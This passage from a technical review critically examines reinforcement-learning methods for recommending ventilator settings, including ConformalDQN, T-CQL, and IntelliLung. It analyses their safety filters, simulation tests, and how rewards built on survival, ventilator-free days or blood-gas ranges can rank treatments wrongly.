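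Yousuf and colleagues also point out that protective protocols give only general guidance and leave the actual settings to clinicians. In the IntelliLung preprint's bins, a rule that kept tidal volume between 4 and 8 ml/kg would still allow about four of the nine volume bins, or about 672 of the 1,512 volume-controlled combinations. This is a problem if the guideline is meant to choose the treatment. It matters less if the guideline is used as a filter, which only has to remove bad options and can let the learned policy choose among the rest.

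### How ConformalDQN calibrates its list of actions

A program can also be limited to actions in which it has high confidence. Eghbali and colleagues developed ConformalDQN, which combines Double DQN with a model $\hat\pi_b(a \mid s)$ of how likely clinicians are to choose each of 343 actions. They trained it on 17,562 patients from MIMIC-IV and set aside 2,927 others, with 23,605 four-hour windows, to calibrate it.

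For each calibration window, the program computes how surprising the clinician's choice was:

$$e_i = 1 - \hat\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)$$

It sorts these scores and takes the $k$-th smallest as a threshold $q$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

Here $n$ is the number of windows and $\alpha$ is the accepted share of misses. Eghbali and colleagues got their best results with $\alpha = 0.15$, which gives $k = 20{,}066$. For a new patient, the program lists every action with a probability of at least $1-q$ and chooses the one with the highest Q-value. If $q$ were 0.97, for example, every action with a probability of 3% or more would be listed.

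If the new window comes from the same population as the calibration windows, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The chance that it is among the lowest $k$ is then at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least 85%, so the list contains the clinician's choice at least 85% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the probability model is poor, because a poor model leads to a higher $q$ and longer lists.

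The guarantee doesn't cover whether the clinician's choice was good, or whether the policy's own choice from the list is safe. In a hospital where every patient received 12 ml/kg, at least 85% of the lists would include a breath of that size. ConformalDQN therefore helps against unfamiliar actions but, like the methods of the first two views, can repeat common mistakes. Raising the guarantee from 85% to 95% doesn't help with this, because it needs longer lists, which filter out fewer actions.

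Eghbali and colleagues estimated 90-day survival at 83.9% for ConformalDQN, 81.7% for conservative Q-learning and 74.9% for the physicians. They converted each policy's estimated return into a survival rate based on how many patients with similar values under the physicians' policy survived. ConformalDQN's estimated gain over the physicians is as large as the survival difference between the two groups in the ARMA trial, but no patient was treated using the policy.

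ConformalDQN mostly chose breaths of 5 to 7.5 ml/kg, which fits the trial evidence. It also tended to choose a PEEP of 0 to 5 cmH2O and 55% oxygen. Eghbali and colleagues call these settings conservative, but low PEEP can injure lungs by letting them empty too far, and protocols for ARDS pair higher oxygen with higher PEEP. A guideline filter might block the combination of low PEEP and 55% oxygen for some patients.

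### When the 85% no longer holds

The 85% is an average over all windows. Imagine that the lists contain the clinician's choice 90% of the time for typical patients, who make up 80% of the windows, and 65% of the time for unusual ones:

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 65\% = 85\%$$

If the same program runs in a hospital where 60% of the windows come from unusual patients, the average falls to 75%. A new treatment protocol could have the same effect, because clinicians would make choices to which the model assigns low probability. Eghbali and colleagues classed about 20% of their patients as atypical and found that ConformalDQN didn't overestimate returns for them, but they don't report how often the lists contained the clinician's choice in that group. They leave for future work a version that adapts to the patient's state.

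Following the policy also changes the states patients reach. The calibration windows come from patients whose earlier settings clinicians chose. If the program chooses a lower PEEP for a day, the patient may reach a state that clinicians' settings seldom produced, and the rank argument would then no longer apply. The 23,605 windows are also not independent, since they come from 2,927 patients, with about eight similar windows per patient.

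A more practical weakness is that when no action passes the threshold, ConformalDQN falls back on plain Double DQN, with its known overestimation, and chooses the highest Q-value among all 343 actions. In the example with a 3% cut-off, this happens whenever the model spreads its probability evenly over 34 or more actions. The fallback therefore tends to apply to patients for whom the model may be least certain what clinicians would do. The batch-constrained filter avoids this problem because it compares each action with the most likely one, which always passes. Another solution would be to give no recommendation and leave the decision to the clinician.

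### T-CQL: a stronger penalty for uncertain patients

Yu and colleagues include uncertainty in the training penalty. Their method, transformer-based conservative Q-learning (T-CQL), uses a transformer, a type of network designed for sequences, to process the patient's recent states. They trained and tested it on 994,080 hours of pressure-controlled ventilation from 11,585 patients, divided into two-hour steps.

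Ordinary conservative Q-learning gives its penalty the same weight for every patient. In T-CQL the weight depends on the state:

$$\alpha(s) = \alpha_0\, e^{\beta u(s)}$$

Here $u(s)$ is the uncertainty score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it affects the penalty. The penalty has its usual weight when $\beta u$ is 0 and is 7.4 times as strong when $\beta u$ is 2. In principle, the policy can depart further from clinicians' habits for patients whose uncertainty scores are low.

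$u(s)$ probably doesn't measure this. The network produces one number for each time step in the patient's history, and $u$ is the variance of these numbers. A patient with a rare disease but steady measurements could score near 0, while a common kind of patient who is changing quickly could score high. Training also pushes $u$ down, because the conservative penalty is never negative and shrinking $u$ can therefore reduce the total loss. Nothing else in the loss pushes $u$ back up. Unless the code prevents this, T-CQL drifts towards ordinary conservative Q-learning with a transformer. Yu and colleagues don't report results without the adaptive weight, so its contribution is unknown.

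The reward includes a sign of possible lung injury. T-CQL keeps DeepVent's final reward of +1 for survival to 90 days and −1 for death. Every earlier step earns

$$r_t = 0.5\,\frac{A_t - A_{t+1}}{A_{\max}} + 0.5\,\frac{D_t - D_{t+1}}{D_{\max}}$$

where $A$ is the APACHE II score and $D$ the driving pressure. If the highest driving pressure in the data were 40 cmH2O, a fall from 18 to 14 would earn 0.05.

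The formula rewards changes in driving pressure and gives little weight to its level. This term is zero for a patient who stays at 20 cmH2O for five days, just as it is for one who stays at 10. The state also leaves out the current ventilator settings, so the policy has no direct measure of the pressure it should lower.

### Tests on 98 simulated patients

Yu and colleagues call their 98 simulated patients "digital twins". The simulator uses equations that describe how air moves through the airways, how gases pass into the blood and how blood circulates. The team created the twins by varying properties such as lung compliance and airway resistance within ranges calibrated on patients from Aachen. A policy chose settings for a twin, the simulator calculated the response, and the policy chose again.

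The table shows how often each policy met the limits on blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and peak airway pressure, and each policy's return as estimated from past records by fitted Q-evaluation.

| Policy | Estimated return | All safety limits met | Driving pressure reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the records | 0.46 | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| Double DQN | excluded | 22.4% | 20.4% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 0.63 | 41.8% | 40.8% |
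| DeepVent | 0.79 | 34.7% | 33.7% |
| T-CQL | 0.87 | 48.0% | 44.9% |

T-CQL did best on every measure, but its lead over the clinicians is small. It met all the limits for 47 of the 98 twins, and the clinicians did so for 43. If these were two separate groups of 98 patients, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because every policy was tested on the same twins, but the paper's margins of error only reflect repeated training runs. Even T-CQL missed at least one limit for more than half of the twins, though some may be so ill that no settings would meet all the limits. The paper doesn't give the best achievable rate.

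DeepVent's result is more informative because its estimated return was far above the clinicians', yet it met the safety limits less often. Yu and colleagues think this suggests that estimates from past records are unreliable. They may be right, but the two tests also measure different things. The estimated return concerns survival, while the twins show blood gases and pressures over a simulated episode.

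The driving-pressure result is partly circular, because T-CQL was rewarded for reducing driving pressure and then tested on the same measure. In pressure-controlled ventilation, the settings largely determine driving pressure and peak pressure, so a simple rule could enforce the peak-pressure limit of 35 cmH2O without simulation. The simulator is most useful when the outcome depends on the patient's response, such as whether a gentler setting still clears enough carbon dioxide.

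A simulator also has errors. The components that Yu and colleagues describe cover air flow, gas exchange and circulation, but not inflammation or the slow tearing of tissue, so a good result can't show that fewer patients would suffer lung injury. Its equations may also be least accurate for severely damaged lungs. But its errors arise differently from the critic's, because the equations come from physiology and can predict a response to settings that clinicians rarely used. A policy that repeatedly leaves simulated patients short of oxygen should not be tried on real ones, but passing in simulation is only an early step in testing. Physiological models can also advise clinicians directly, and a randomised trial has tested such advice.

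### Adding the limits to bins and continuous settings

Guideline rules are easiest to add when ventilator settings are divided into bins. The IntelliLung method already keeps a table of allowed combinations, and a rule can remove rows from it according to the patient's state. For example, a rule could block PEEP 5 with 40% oxygen when blood oxygen is low, without needing recorded deaths to learn from. This would fix the factored critic's worst failure in the earlier example, where it rated that pair as harmless for severely ill patients. T-CQL's variable penalty could also replace the binned method's fixed penalty if a better uncertainty score were available.

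Cutting continuous settings back to a limit after the policy has chosen them can leave a poor combination of settings. Suppose a policy chooses 14 breaths a minute of 10 ml/kg for a 70 kg patient, and a rule cuts the breath to 8 ml/kg. If 150 ml of each breath is wasted, useful ventilation falls from 7.7 to 5.7 litres a minute, and the policy has not raised the rate to compensate. Applying the limit during training is better. When HybridIQL imitates clinicians, it could give no weight to recorded actions that break a rule, while its critic still learns from what happened to those patients. Its estimate of the value of good choices, $V(s)$, would also have to leave out the forbidden actions.

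ConformalDQN's calibration needs a discrete set of actions, and Eghbali and colleagues leave continuous settings for future work. HybridEDAC already measures uncertainty by the disagreement among its critics. Any of these methods can be used with simulated patients if the simulator accepts the same settings.

Limits from guidelines and limits from the records can also conflict. If a guideline permits only breaths of 4 to 8 ml/kg and every similar patient in the records received 10 or more, no action satisfies both. The program then can't learn from the records which permitted setting is best, so it should leave the choice to a clinician.

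## Which outcome to reward: survival, ventilator-free days or physiological ranges

A guideline filter can remove bad settings, but the reward determines which of the remaining ones the policy prefers. Researchers have mostly rewarded survival, ventilator-free days, or keeping measurements such as blood oxygen within set limits. These rewards can rank the same two treatments in opposite orders.

### Survival

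Survival is the strongest candidate for the reward because it is what patients and their families most want from intensive care. A policy can't increase this reward just by improving the readings on a monitor, and hospitals record deaths more reliably than most other data.

An algorithm can learn little about ventilator settings from deaths because there are too few of them. Wiki Journal Club's *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, a summary of the VentAI paper, reports that 11.1% of the MIMIC-III patients died in hospital and 15.8% died within 90 days. If better settings could cut 90-day mortality from 15.8% to 13.8%, a randomised trial would need about 4,900 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would compare only two treatments. IntelliLung has 12,951 episodes for thousands of combinations of settings, which clinicians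 did not choose at random.

Much of what decides survival also has little to do with the ventilator. In the VentAI figures, roughly 30% of deaths within 90 days happened after the patient had left hospital. Other deaths result from cancer, a new infection or a family's decision to stop treatment.

It is harder to separate the effect of the settings from how ill the patient was to begin with. The state listed in the June 2025 IntelliLung preprint omits the current oxygen setting, so a patient who needs 80% oxygen can have the same state as one who needs 40%. The patient on 80% is more likely to die, and the critic may wrongly attribute that risk to the oxygen. A policy that follows the critic's estimates would then turn the oxygen down for someone who needs it. More data from the same hospitals wouldn't correct the mistake.

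A survival reward also comes only once per stay, so DeepVent adds an APACHE II term that gives rewards during the stay. The appendix *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model* likewise combines an interim reward for gas exchange with an end-of-stay reward whose death penalties depend on when the patient died.

### Ventilator-free days

Suppose two patients survive, one after 5 days on the ventilator and the other after 20. A survival reward is the same for both, although more time on the ventilator brings more risk of pneumonia and weakened breathing muscles. A reward based on ventilator-free days (VFD), counted over 28 days, is 23 points for the first patient and 8 for the second.

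The usual definition follows Schoenfeld, Bernard and the ARDS Network (2002), in *Statistical evaluation of ventilator-free days as an efficacy measure*:

$$\text{VFD} = \begin{cases} 28 - x & \text{if the patient survives and comes off the ventilator for good after } x < 28 \text{ days} \\ 0 & \text{if the patient dies within 28 days, or needs the ventilator for 28 days or more} \end{cases}$$

Time on the ventilator is a poor measure on its own because patients who die early spend few days on it, so a deadly treatment could appear to shorten ventilation. Counting ventilator-free days reduces this problem by scoring deaths as zero. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* gives statistical power as a key reason for using this measure, because a number between 0 and 28 can reveal a treatment effect with fewer patients than a yes-or-no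 outcome. An algorithm that learns from records benefits in the same way, since the score distinguishes among survivors, who are the large majority of patients.

Studies calculate VFD differently. *Prognostic Influence of Lung Compliance in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* uses a 30-day window, assigns zero VFD to patients who die within it, and counts an extubation (removal of the breathing tube) as successful only if it lasts more than 48 hours. *Effect of Early vs. Delayed or No Intubation on Clinical Outcomes* also excludes periods of 48 hours or less off the ventilator, but starts counting when breathing fails, which may be before the patient is on a ventilator.

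In the trial *Effects of mechanical insufflation-exsufflation on ventilator-free days in intensive care unit subjects*, each 24 hours a patient spends alive and off the ventilator counts as a ventilator-free day, even if the patient later goes back on. *Comparison of qSOFA and SIRS for predicting adverse outcomes of patients* excludes the days after death but gives no rule for cancelling the days before it. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* assigns zero ventilator-free days to patients who die in hospital, so someone who dies at home on day 20 still keeps some. It also counts breathing support through a mask as ventilation.

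IntelliLung uses its own versions. Write $t_{mv}$ for the time at which an episode of ventilation ends, $t_{re}$ for the time of reintubation (putting the tube back), $t_{death}$ for the time of death and $T$ for the length of the window, all counted from the start of the episode. The June 2025 preprint credits the days between extubation and death, so its score amounts to

$$\text{VFD}_{2025} = \max\big(0,\ \min(t_{re},\, t_{death},\, T) - t_{mv}\big)$$

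According to the machine-written summary of the revised paper by Yousuf and colleagues, the newer formula sets the score to zero for patients who die:

$$\text{VFD}_{2026} = \text{alive} \times \max\big(0,\ \min(t_{re},\, 30) - t_{mv}\big)$$

Here "alive" is 1 for survivors and 0 for everyone else. The summary gives no date by which the patient must still be alive, and the revised paper's abstract mentions ventilator-free days but gives no formula. The change is therefore likely but not certain.

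Four invented patients show how much the rules matter. All scores use a 28-day window.

- Patient A comes off the ventilator on day 5 and survives.
- Patient B comes off on day 5, goes back on 36 hours later, comes off for good on day 12 and survives.
- Patient C dies on the ventilator on day 10.
- Patient D comes off on day 5 and dies in hospital on day 20.

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
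| Zero for any death, and extubation must last over 48 hours | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Every full 24 hours alive and off the ventilator counts | 23 | 17 | 0 | 15 |
| IntelliLung preprint, June 2025 | 23 | 1.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Revised IntelliLung paper, according to the summary | 23 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Patient B's score of 1.5 days covers only the first episode. IntelliLung starts a new episode after a gap of 6 hours, and if the day count also restarts, the second stretch of 5.5 days earns 22.5 points, almost as many as Patient A gets. The formula therefore heavily penalizes the settings used before a failed extubation but doesn't count the failure when scoring the settings used afterwards.

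Patient D is a more serious problem. Under the preprint's rule, D scores 15 points, while a patient who needs 14 days of ventilation and goes home scores 14. The revised rule is better, although a death two weeks after extubation may have nothing to do with the ventilator, and a zero would then penalize good settings. Some patients die because the tube came out too early or because their lungs were already damaged, and a reward that scores these deaths higher than a slow recovery is hard to defend.

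### What a ventilator-free day can hide

Even the standard definition of ventilator-free days (VFD) gives a score of zero both to a patient who dies on day 2 and to one who survives after 28 days on the ventilator. An algorithm that learns only from VFD therefore gets the same reward for both outcomes.

Averages can also conceal extra deaths. Suppose that under clinicians' settings 84% of patients survive, each after 10 days of ventilation, and that under a new policy 80% survive, each after 8 days:

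$$0.84 \times (28-10) = 15.1 \qquad\qquad 0.80 \times (28-8) = 16.0$$

The new policy scores 0.9 ventilator-free days better, although four more patients in every hundred die. The ranking would reverse only if a death scored −22 days or lower instead of zero. Scoring a death as zero is therefore a choice about how to weigh deaths against days on the ventilator, though the standard score leaves that choice implicit.

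*Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* lists several other ways to analyse deaths and time on the ventilator. One is the win ratio, which compares pairs of patients, one from each group. In the usual form, if only one patient survived, that patient wins; otherwise the one with the shorter time on the ventilator wins. Although survival is compared first, the new policy in the example above wins 80% of the pairs and loses 17%, because both patients survive in most pairs and time then decides. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (Verghis, McDowell and colleagues, 2023) re-analyses data from ARDS studies, and its keywords include hurdle models, which analyse the zeros separately from the size of the positive scores. For a learned policy, the simplest protection is to report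 deaths and survivors' time on the ventilator separately.

VFD also depends on when clinicians take the tube out, and none of IntelliLung's six settings controls that decision. For example, two hospitals might treat identical patients. One checks every morning whether patients can breathe alone and usually sets PEEP to 5, while the other checks every second day and usually sets it to 8. The first hospital's patients come off the ventilator sooner because of the daily checks, but a critic whose inputs don't include the checks may assign a higher value to the lower PEEP.

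In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) found that their first learning method did not converge. They traced the failure to features tied to length of stay and the number of intubations and extubations, which also depend on shortages of intensive-care beds and doctors' personal preferences.

Low settings also come before extubation regardless of their effect on the lungs. The hospital guidelines that Yu, Liu and Zhao used allow extubation only at a PEEP of 8 or less and at most 50% oxygen, so clinicians lower both as a patient recovers. A critic can easily overvalue low settings as a result, because they are a sign of recovery and not its cause. Rewarding survival has the same problem, but VFD is more affected because extubation is part of the score.

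### Physiological ranges

Blood oxygen can respond to a change in settings within minutes, and carbon dioxide within an hour or so. A reward for keeping these measurements within set ranges gives the algorithm feedback at every step, soon after the action that caused it, before a new infection or a decision about extubation can interfere. Clinicians can also read the ranges and object to them.

The IntelliLung range reward uses seven measurements. According to the summary of the revised paper, experts from several hospitals chose the measurements and their weights by the Delphi method, in which a panel votes in rounds and sees the group's answers between them.

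| Measurement | What it shows | Weight out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| PaO2 | Pressure of oxygen in arterial blood | 6 for PaO2, SaO2 and SpO2 together |
| SaO2 | Share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, from a blood sample | (included above) |
| SpO2 | The same share, estimated through the skin by a clip | (included above) |
| PaCO2 | Pressure of carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 2 |
| pH | Acidity of the blood | 3 for pH and mean arterial pressure together |
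| Mean arterial pressure | Average blood pressure | (included above) |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | 1 |

The reward adds a measurement's full weight if the value is within its limits and nothing if it is outside them. The upper limit is 55 mmHg for carbon dioxide and 109 beats per minute for heart rate. A patient at 56 mmHg therefore scores the same as one at 90. The reward for that hour doesn't rise if the policy brings a patient from 90 down to 60, or fall if a value already out of range gets worse. The critic can learn that 90 is more dangerous than 56 only from what happens later in the stay.

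The reward gives half its weight to oxygen, which it in effect counts three times. PaO2, SaO2 and SpO2 describe nearly the same thing and usually rise together when a clinician increases the inspired oxygen. If all three are out of range and that one change corrects them, the hour's reward rises by 0.5, compared with 0.17 for bringing carbon dioxide into range. Measuring saturation in two ways helps detect a faulty pulse oximeter, but it doesn't justify rewarding the same improvement three times.

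The feedback is also slower than it looks, because PaO2, SaO2, PaCO2 and pH come from blood samples that staff often take several hours apart. The IntelliLung team carried the last value forward between samples. Suppose a clinician raises the breathing rate at 8:00, carbon dioxide falls by 9:00, and the next sample is at 12:00. The records show the old value until noon, so the reward arrives four steps after the decision. The critic can still credit the 8:00 decision, but by then the clinician may have changed other settings.

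The list also has no measure of lung stretch, so a policy can earn points by giving larger breaths, as in the earlier carbon dioxide example, without losing any for straining the lung.

### When better oxygen meant more deaths

A surrogate outcome is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, such as blood oxygen in place of survival. *Matching-Based Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning Applied to Mechanical Ventilation* (2024) evaluates policies by whether they raise blood oxygen saturation (SpO2). SpO2 is easy to measure, but giving more inspired oxygen usually raises it whether or not the patient benefits.

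ARMA, the ARDS Network's 2000 trial comparing smaller and larger breaths, is the best-known warning against judging ventilator settings by oxygenation. On the first day, oxygenation was worse with the smaller breaths. The ratio of PaO2 to the fraction of inspired oxygen, the usual measure, averaged about 158 in that group and 176 in the group with larger breaths. A doctor who judged the treatments by this ratio would have chosen the larger breaths, but about nine more patients in every hundred died with them.

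Patients given smaller breaths had an average of 12 ventilator-free days, compared with 10 in the other group, and were also more likely to survive. Comparing ventilator-free days would therefore have identified the better treatment in this trial, though one trial can't show that the score always does.

IntelliLung's range reward would probably have scored the smaller and larger breaths about equally. The trial's protocol aimed for the same blood oxygen in both groups, and clinicians adjusted inspired oxygen and PEEP to reach it. The three oxygen measurements would therefore have been similar, and the reward does not include how much oxygen a patient needed to reach that target. On the first day, average carbon dioxide was about 40 mmHg with the smaller breaths and 35 with the larger ones, both well below the limit of 55. Among patients near that limit, the larger breaths would have scored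 higher. A reward that scores these two treatments equally, or the deadlier one slightly higher, needs another term to correct it.

Oxygen trials also raise doubts about the weight of 6. UK-ROX, reported in 2025, assigned about 16,500 ventilated adults either to an SpO2 target of 88–92% or to usual care, which involved more oxygen. In the first group 35.4% died within 90 days, compared with 34.9% in the second. This suggests that the difference between, say, 90% and 95% has little effect on survival for the average patient. The trial didn't test saturations as low as 75%, so it doesn't show that they are safe.

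If the lower limit for SpO2 were 92%, most hours in the UK-ROX group given less oxygen would earn no SpO2 points, although mortality was barely higher in that group than in the other. Those hours would earn the points under a limit of 88%, the one in the extubation guidelines that Yu, Liu and Zhao used. The choice between these two defensible limits could therefore change the reward more than bringing carbon dioxide under control does, especially if the limits for PaO2 and SaO2 moved too. An upper limit also matters, because without one a policy could earn full marks by giving every patient too much oxygen.

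Physiological ranges are still useful for detecting immediate danger. Severe lack of oxygen can kill within minutes, and a policy trained only on ventilator-free days would have very few examples of it to learn from. The evidence supports using ranges to guard against extreme values more than it supports using them to measure how good a treatment is.

### Inferring the aim from clinicians' choices

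Experts can list what matters to a patient more easily than they can weigh one item against another. But clinicians make those trade-offs every day, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the weights from their recorded decisions by looking for a reward that would make those decisions look sensible.

In their 2019 study, Yu and colleagues applied this to the decision to take patients off the ventilator and to doses of propofol, a sedative. The policy chose between ventilator on and off and among four levels of propofol, which gives eight actions and leaves out settings such as PEEP. Their reward had seven parts with weights $C_1$ to $C_7$, covering stable vital signs, sudden changes, successful and premature extubation, and time on the ventilator. They assumed that clinicians choose better actions more often but not always:

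$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a')}}$$

$Q^*$ is the value of an action under the best policy for a given set of weights, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably clinicians pick the better action. With $\alpha = 1$ and two actions worth −5 and −4, they would choose the better one 73% of the time. The program tries a set of weights, learns a policy for them, calculates how probable the recorded choices would be, and then adjusts the weights to make those choices more probable.

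The inferred weights were 0.26 for staying within safe limits and 0.28 for time on the ventilator, about twice the 0.14 that each part of the reward would get under equal weighting. Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about stability and time on the ventilator.

The results don't support such a definite reading. The policy with inferred weights matched the doctors' complete action in 53.9% of the test steps, and the policy with equal weights matched it in 53.5%. Two very different sets of weights predict the doctors' choices almost equally well, so we can't tell from those choices which set the doctors had in mind.

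The 99.7% agreement on the ventilator alone means little. The 141 test patients contributed about 150,000 ten-minute steps, or more than 1,000 each. If a typical patient goes on or off the ventilator twice, a rule that always keeps the patient's current ventilation status would be right about 99.8% of the time.

The formulas also make it less clear what the weights mean. The paper describes $C_6$ as a penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but the printed formula adds it to the reward. If the program followed the formula, $C_6$, the largest weight, would favour keeping patients on the ventilator.

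The reward term for stable vital signs changes gradually over a few units around each limit. This works for heart rate but hardly at all for pH, where a fall of 0.4 can be life-threatening. With limits of 7.3 and 7.5 and pH in its usual units, a normal 7.4 scores 0.550 and a dangerous 7.0 scores 0.548. Unless the program rescaled pH, the finding that doctors value stability applies to heart rate and breathing rate, not pH.

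Yu and colleagues also excluded patients who weren't successfully discharged, so their training data included no decisions that preceded a death in hospital. Even a perfect version of the method would infer a reward that reflects clinicians' habits as well as their goals. Where most patients with ARDS receive breaths that are too large, the inferred reward would give little weight to protecting the lungs. It could still help a panel that has already chosen its weights. If clinicians' decisions imply that oxygen counts for much less than 6 of the 12 points, the panel can ask whether the doctors or the weights are wrong.

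## How the parts of the reward are weighted and checked

An algorithm maximises a single number, so someone has to decide how many hours of good blood gases are worth one fewer day on the ventilator. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) warn in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* that small changes in the reward can greatly change the learned policy.

IntelliLung's reward for each hour has three parts:

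$$r_t = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{7} m_i\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is within its limits}] \;-\; 1 \;+\; w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{T}$$

The first part is the range reward, where $m_i$ is the weight of measurement $x_i$. The second is the hourly penalty. In the third, $T$ is the 30-day window and $w$ is the weight of ventilator-free days (VFD).

The invented patient from earlier had only the heart rate out of range at hour 2, so the first two parts of the reward came to −0.08. If that patient survives and comes off the ventilator after 5 days, VFD is 25. With $w = 0.5$, the value in the revised paper, the third part adds 0.42, and the total reward for that hour is 0.33. Coming off the ventilator a day sooner would add about 0.017 to each hour's reward, a tenth of the reward for having carbon dioxide in range.

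### At the end of the stay or every hour

The obvious time to give a reward for ventilator-free days is the end of the episode, when the number is first known. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, however, a reward 10 days away keeps only $0.99^{240} \approx 9\%$ of its value, and one 20 days away keeps less than 1%.

A larger $w$ doesn't solve this. Suppose $w$ is 100 and a survivor spends 10 days on the ventilator. The final reward is then 67 points, which in the last hours of the stay far outweighs the range reward of at most 1 point an hour. Discounted to the first hour, the final reward is only 6 points, while the other two parts add up to −18 if the range reward is 0.8 an hour.

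The June 2025 preprint reports the same dilemma in experiments with five policies for each value of $w$. A high $w$ made the range reward irrelevant, while with a low $w$ the critic didn't credit early decisions with the ventilator-free days that followed.

Raising the discount factor to 0.999 would keep 79% of the value of a reward 10 days away, but a steady hourly error could then add up to 1,000 times its size, compared with 100 times at 0.99. The IntelliLung team avoided a higher discount factor because it can make value estimates much more variable where data are sparse.

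They instead give every hour of an episode the same VFD reward, so there is no delay even for the first hour. But the reward for hour 1 then includes the effect of what clinicians did on day 4, and it doesn't change if the new policy would act differently that day. The Bellman equation assumes that an hour's reward doesn't depend on later decisions. The resulting error should be small for a policy close to the clinicians' and grow as the policy departs from theirs.

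### Longer stays can earn more

The preprint acknowledges that repeating a final reward at every step usually encourages longer episodes. It argues that the VFD reward avoids this by falling to zero as the stay approaches the end of the window. It rejects an hourly reward for survival because that reward would not shrink over time.

But the fall to zero only guarantees that very long stays score badly. A survivor ventilated for $d$ days earns $w(1 - d/30)$ in each of $24d$ hours, so the undiscounted VFD part is

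$$24\,d\,w\left(1 - \frac{d}{30}\right)$$

This rises until day 15. The table is calculated from the formula, not taken from the IntelliLung experiments. The last two columns include the penalty and a range reward of 0.8 an hour, with $w = 0.5$.

| Days on the ventilator | VFD part, undiscounted | VFD part, discounted | Whole reward, undiscounted | Whole reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
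| 1 | 23w | 21w | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 100w | 58w | 26.0 | 15.2 |
| 9 | 151w | 62w | 32.4 | 13.3 |
| 15 | 180w | 49w | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 100w | 17w | −70.0 | −11.6 |

With discounting, the VFD part of the reward peaks near 8 days on the ventilator, and the whole reward peaks just before 6. If the range reward is the same every hour, 5 days on the ventilator therefore score two and a half times as much as 1 day. The mean IntelliLung episode lasts about 4 days, so for many patients a longer time on the ventilator earns a higher reward.

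The incentive is stronger later in a stay, because a Q-value counts only future rewards. Suppose a patient could come off the ventilator after 9 days. Stopping then ends the episode and adds nothing, but another day on it adds 24 × (0.5 × 20/30 − 0.2) = 3.2 points. In this example, each extra day adds points until day 18, although the undiscounted total for the whole stay peaks at day 9.

According to a machine-written summary of the revised paper by Yousuf and colleagues, the −1 is meant to stop the policy from prolonging ventilation to collect range rewards. It does, since the range reward never exceeds 1. The summary does not address the same problem with the VFD part. At a range reward of 0.8, every extra day lowers the undiscounted total only if $w$ is 0.2 or less. If all seven measurements are in range, any positive $w$ is too high.

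A larger hourly penalty would remove the incentive to prolong ventilation, but it would make early deaths score better. A patient who dies on the ventilator has no ventilator-free days, so each hour adds zero or less to the score and a quicker death scores higher. At a range reward of 0.8, dying after 1 day scores −4.8 before discounting, while surviving after 25 days of ventilation scores −70. Discounting narrows the gap, with scores of −4.3 and −11.6.

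Dying patients usually have worse measurements. If the patient who dies receives only 0.3 an hour for those measurements, the discounted score is −15.0, slightly below the survivor's. But whether the reward ranks death below a slow recovery shouldn't depend on blood gases and a discount factor. A separate penalty for death would be a simple correction, but neither version of the formula includes one.

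It is unclear how much this would change the treatment. IntelliLung doesn't control extubation, but a policy could delay it by keeping PEEP or inspired oxygen slightly higher. HybridEDAC has more freedom to do this than HybridIQL. Researchers could test for this by training the same algorithm with the VFD reward given at the end, then comparing the settings the two versions recommend for patients who are nearly ready to come off the ventilator.

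DeepVent and the T-CQL method of Yu and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because their rewards during the stay depend on improvement.

### What the correlation tests measure

The IntelliLung team also tested whether the critic's values reflected their goals. They used Spearman's correlation to compare each episode's average Q-value with its average range reward and with its length. This correlation is 1 when two measures rank the episodes in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. For comparison, they trained critics with a final reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death.

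| Reward in the June 2025 preprint | Correlation with range reward | Correlation with episode length |
|---|---|---|
| VFD at every step, with ranges | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Mortality | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Mortality, with ranges | 0.04 | −0.33 |

The preprint concludes that the VFD reward captures both goals, while the mortality reward outweighs the reward for physiological ranges. The correlation of 0.37 is similar to the result with no VFD term, so at least the hourly VFD reward didn't outweigh the range reward.

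This is a useful check on the scale of the parts, but it is partly circular, because a critic trained on range rewards should give higher values to episodes that earn more of them. A reward for a harmful range of blood pressures could have passed the same test.

The mortality reward probably scored low because it was so large. Over an average stay of 97 hours, a range reward of 0.8 rather than 0.6 adds about 12 points after discounting, while survival rather than death adds about 75, discounted to the first hour. A smaller mortality reward might have given the ranges more influence, but the preprint tested only one size.

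The correlations with episode length are even weaker evidence. The correlation is −0.33 for the VFD reward and −0.31 for the mortality reward, which has no term for time on the ventilator. Discounting alone can produce a negative correlation, because the average hour of a longer episode is further from the final reward. For a survivor, a perfect critic would give an average value of 89 over a 1-day episode and 38 over a 10-day episode. The correlation for the VFD reward therefore doesn't show that it favours shorter ventilation.

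None of these correlations tests whether the critic ranks settings correctly for a given patient. Imagine a critic with these values:

| | PEEP 5 | PEEP 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill patients | −2 | −3 |
| Severely ill patients | −7 | −8 |

Mildly ill patients have better measurements and shorter stays, so the estimated values correlate well with both. But if severely ill patients need a PEEP of 14, the policy gives all of them the wrong pressure. Adding 10 to the values of both settings for the severely ill would reverse the ranking of patients and spoil the correlations, but the policy would choose the same settings, because its choices depend on differences in value between actions in the same state. The correlation tests mostly measure differences between patients.

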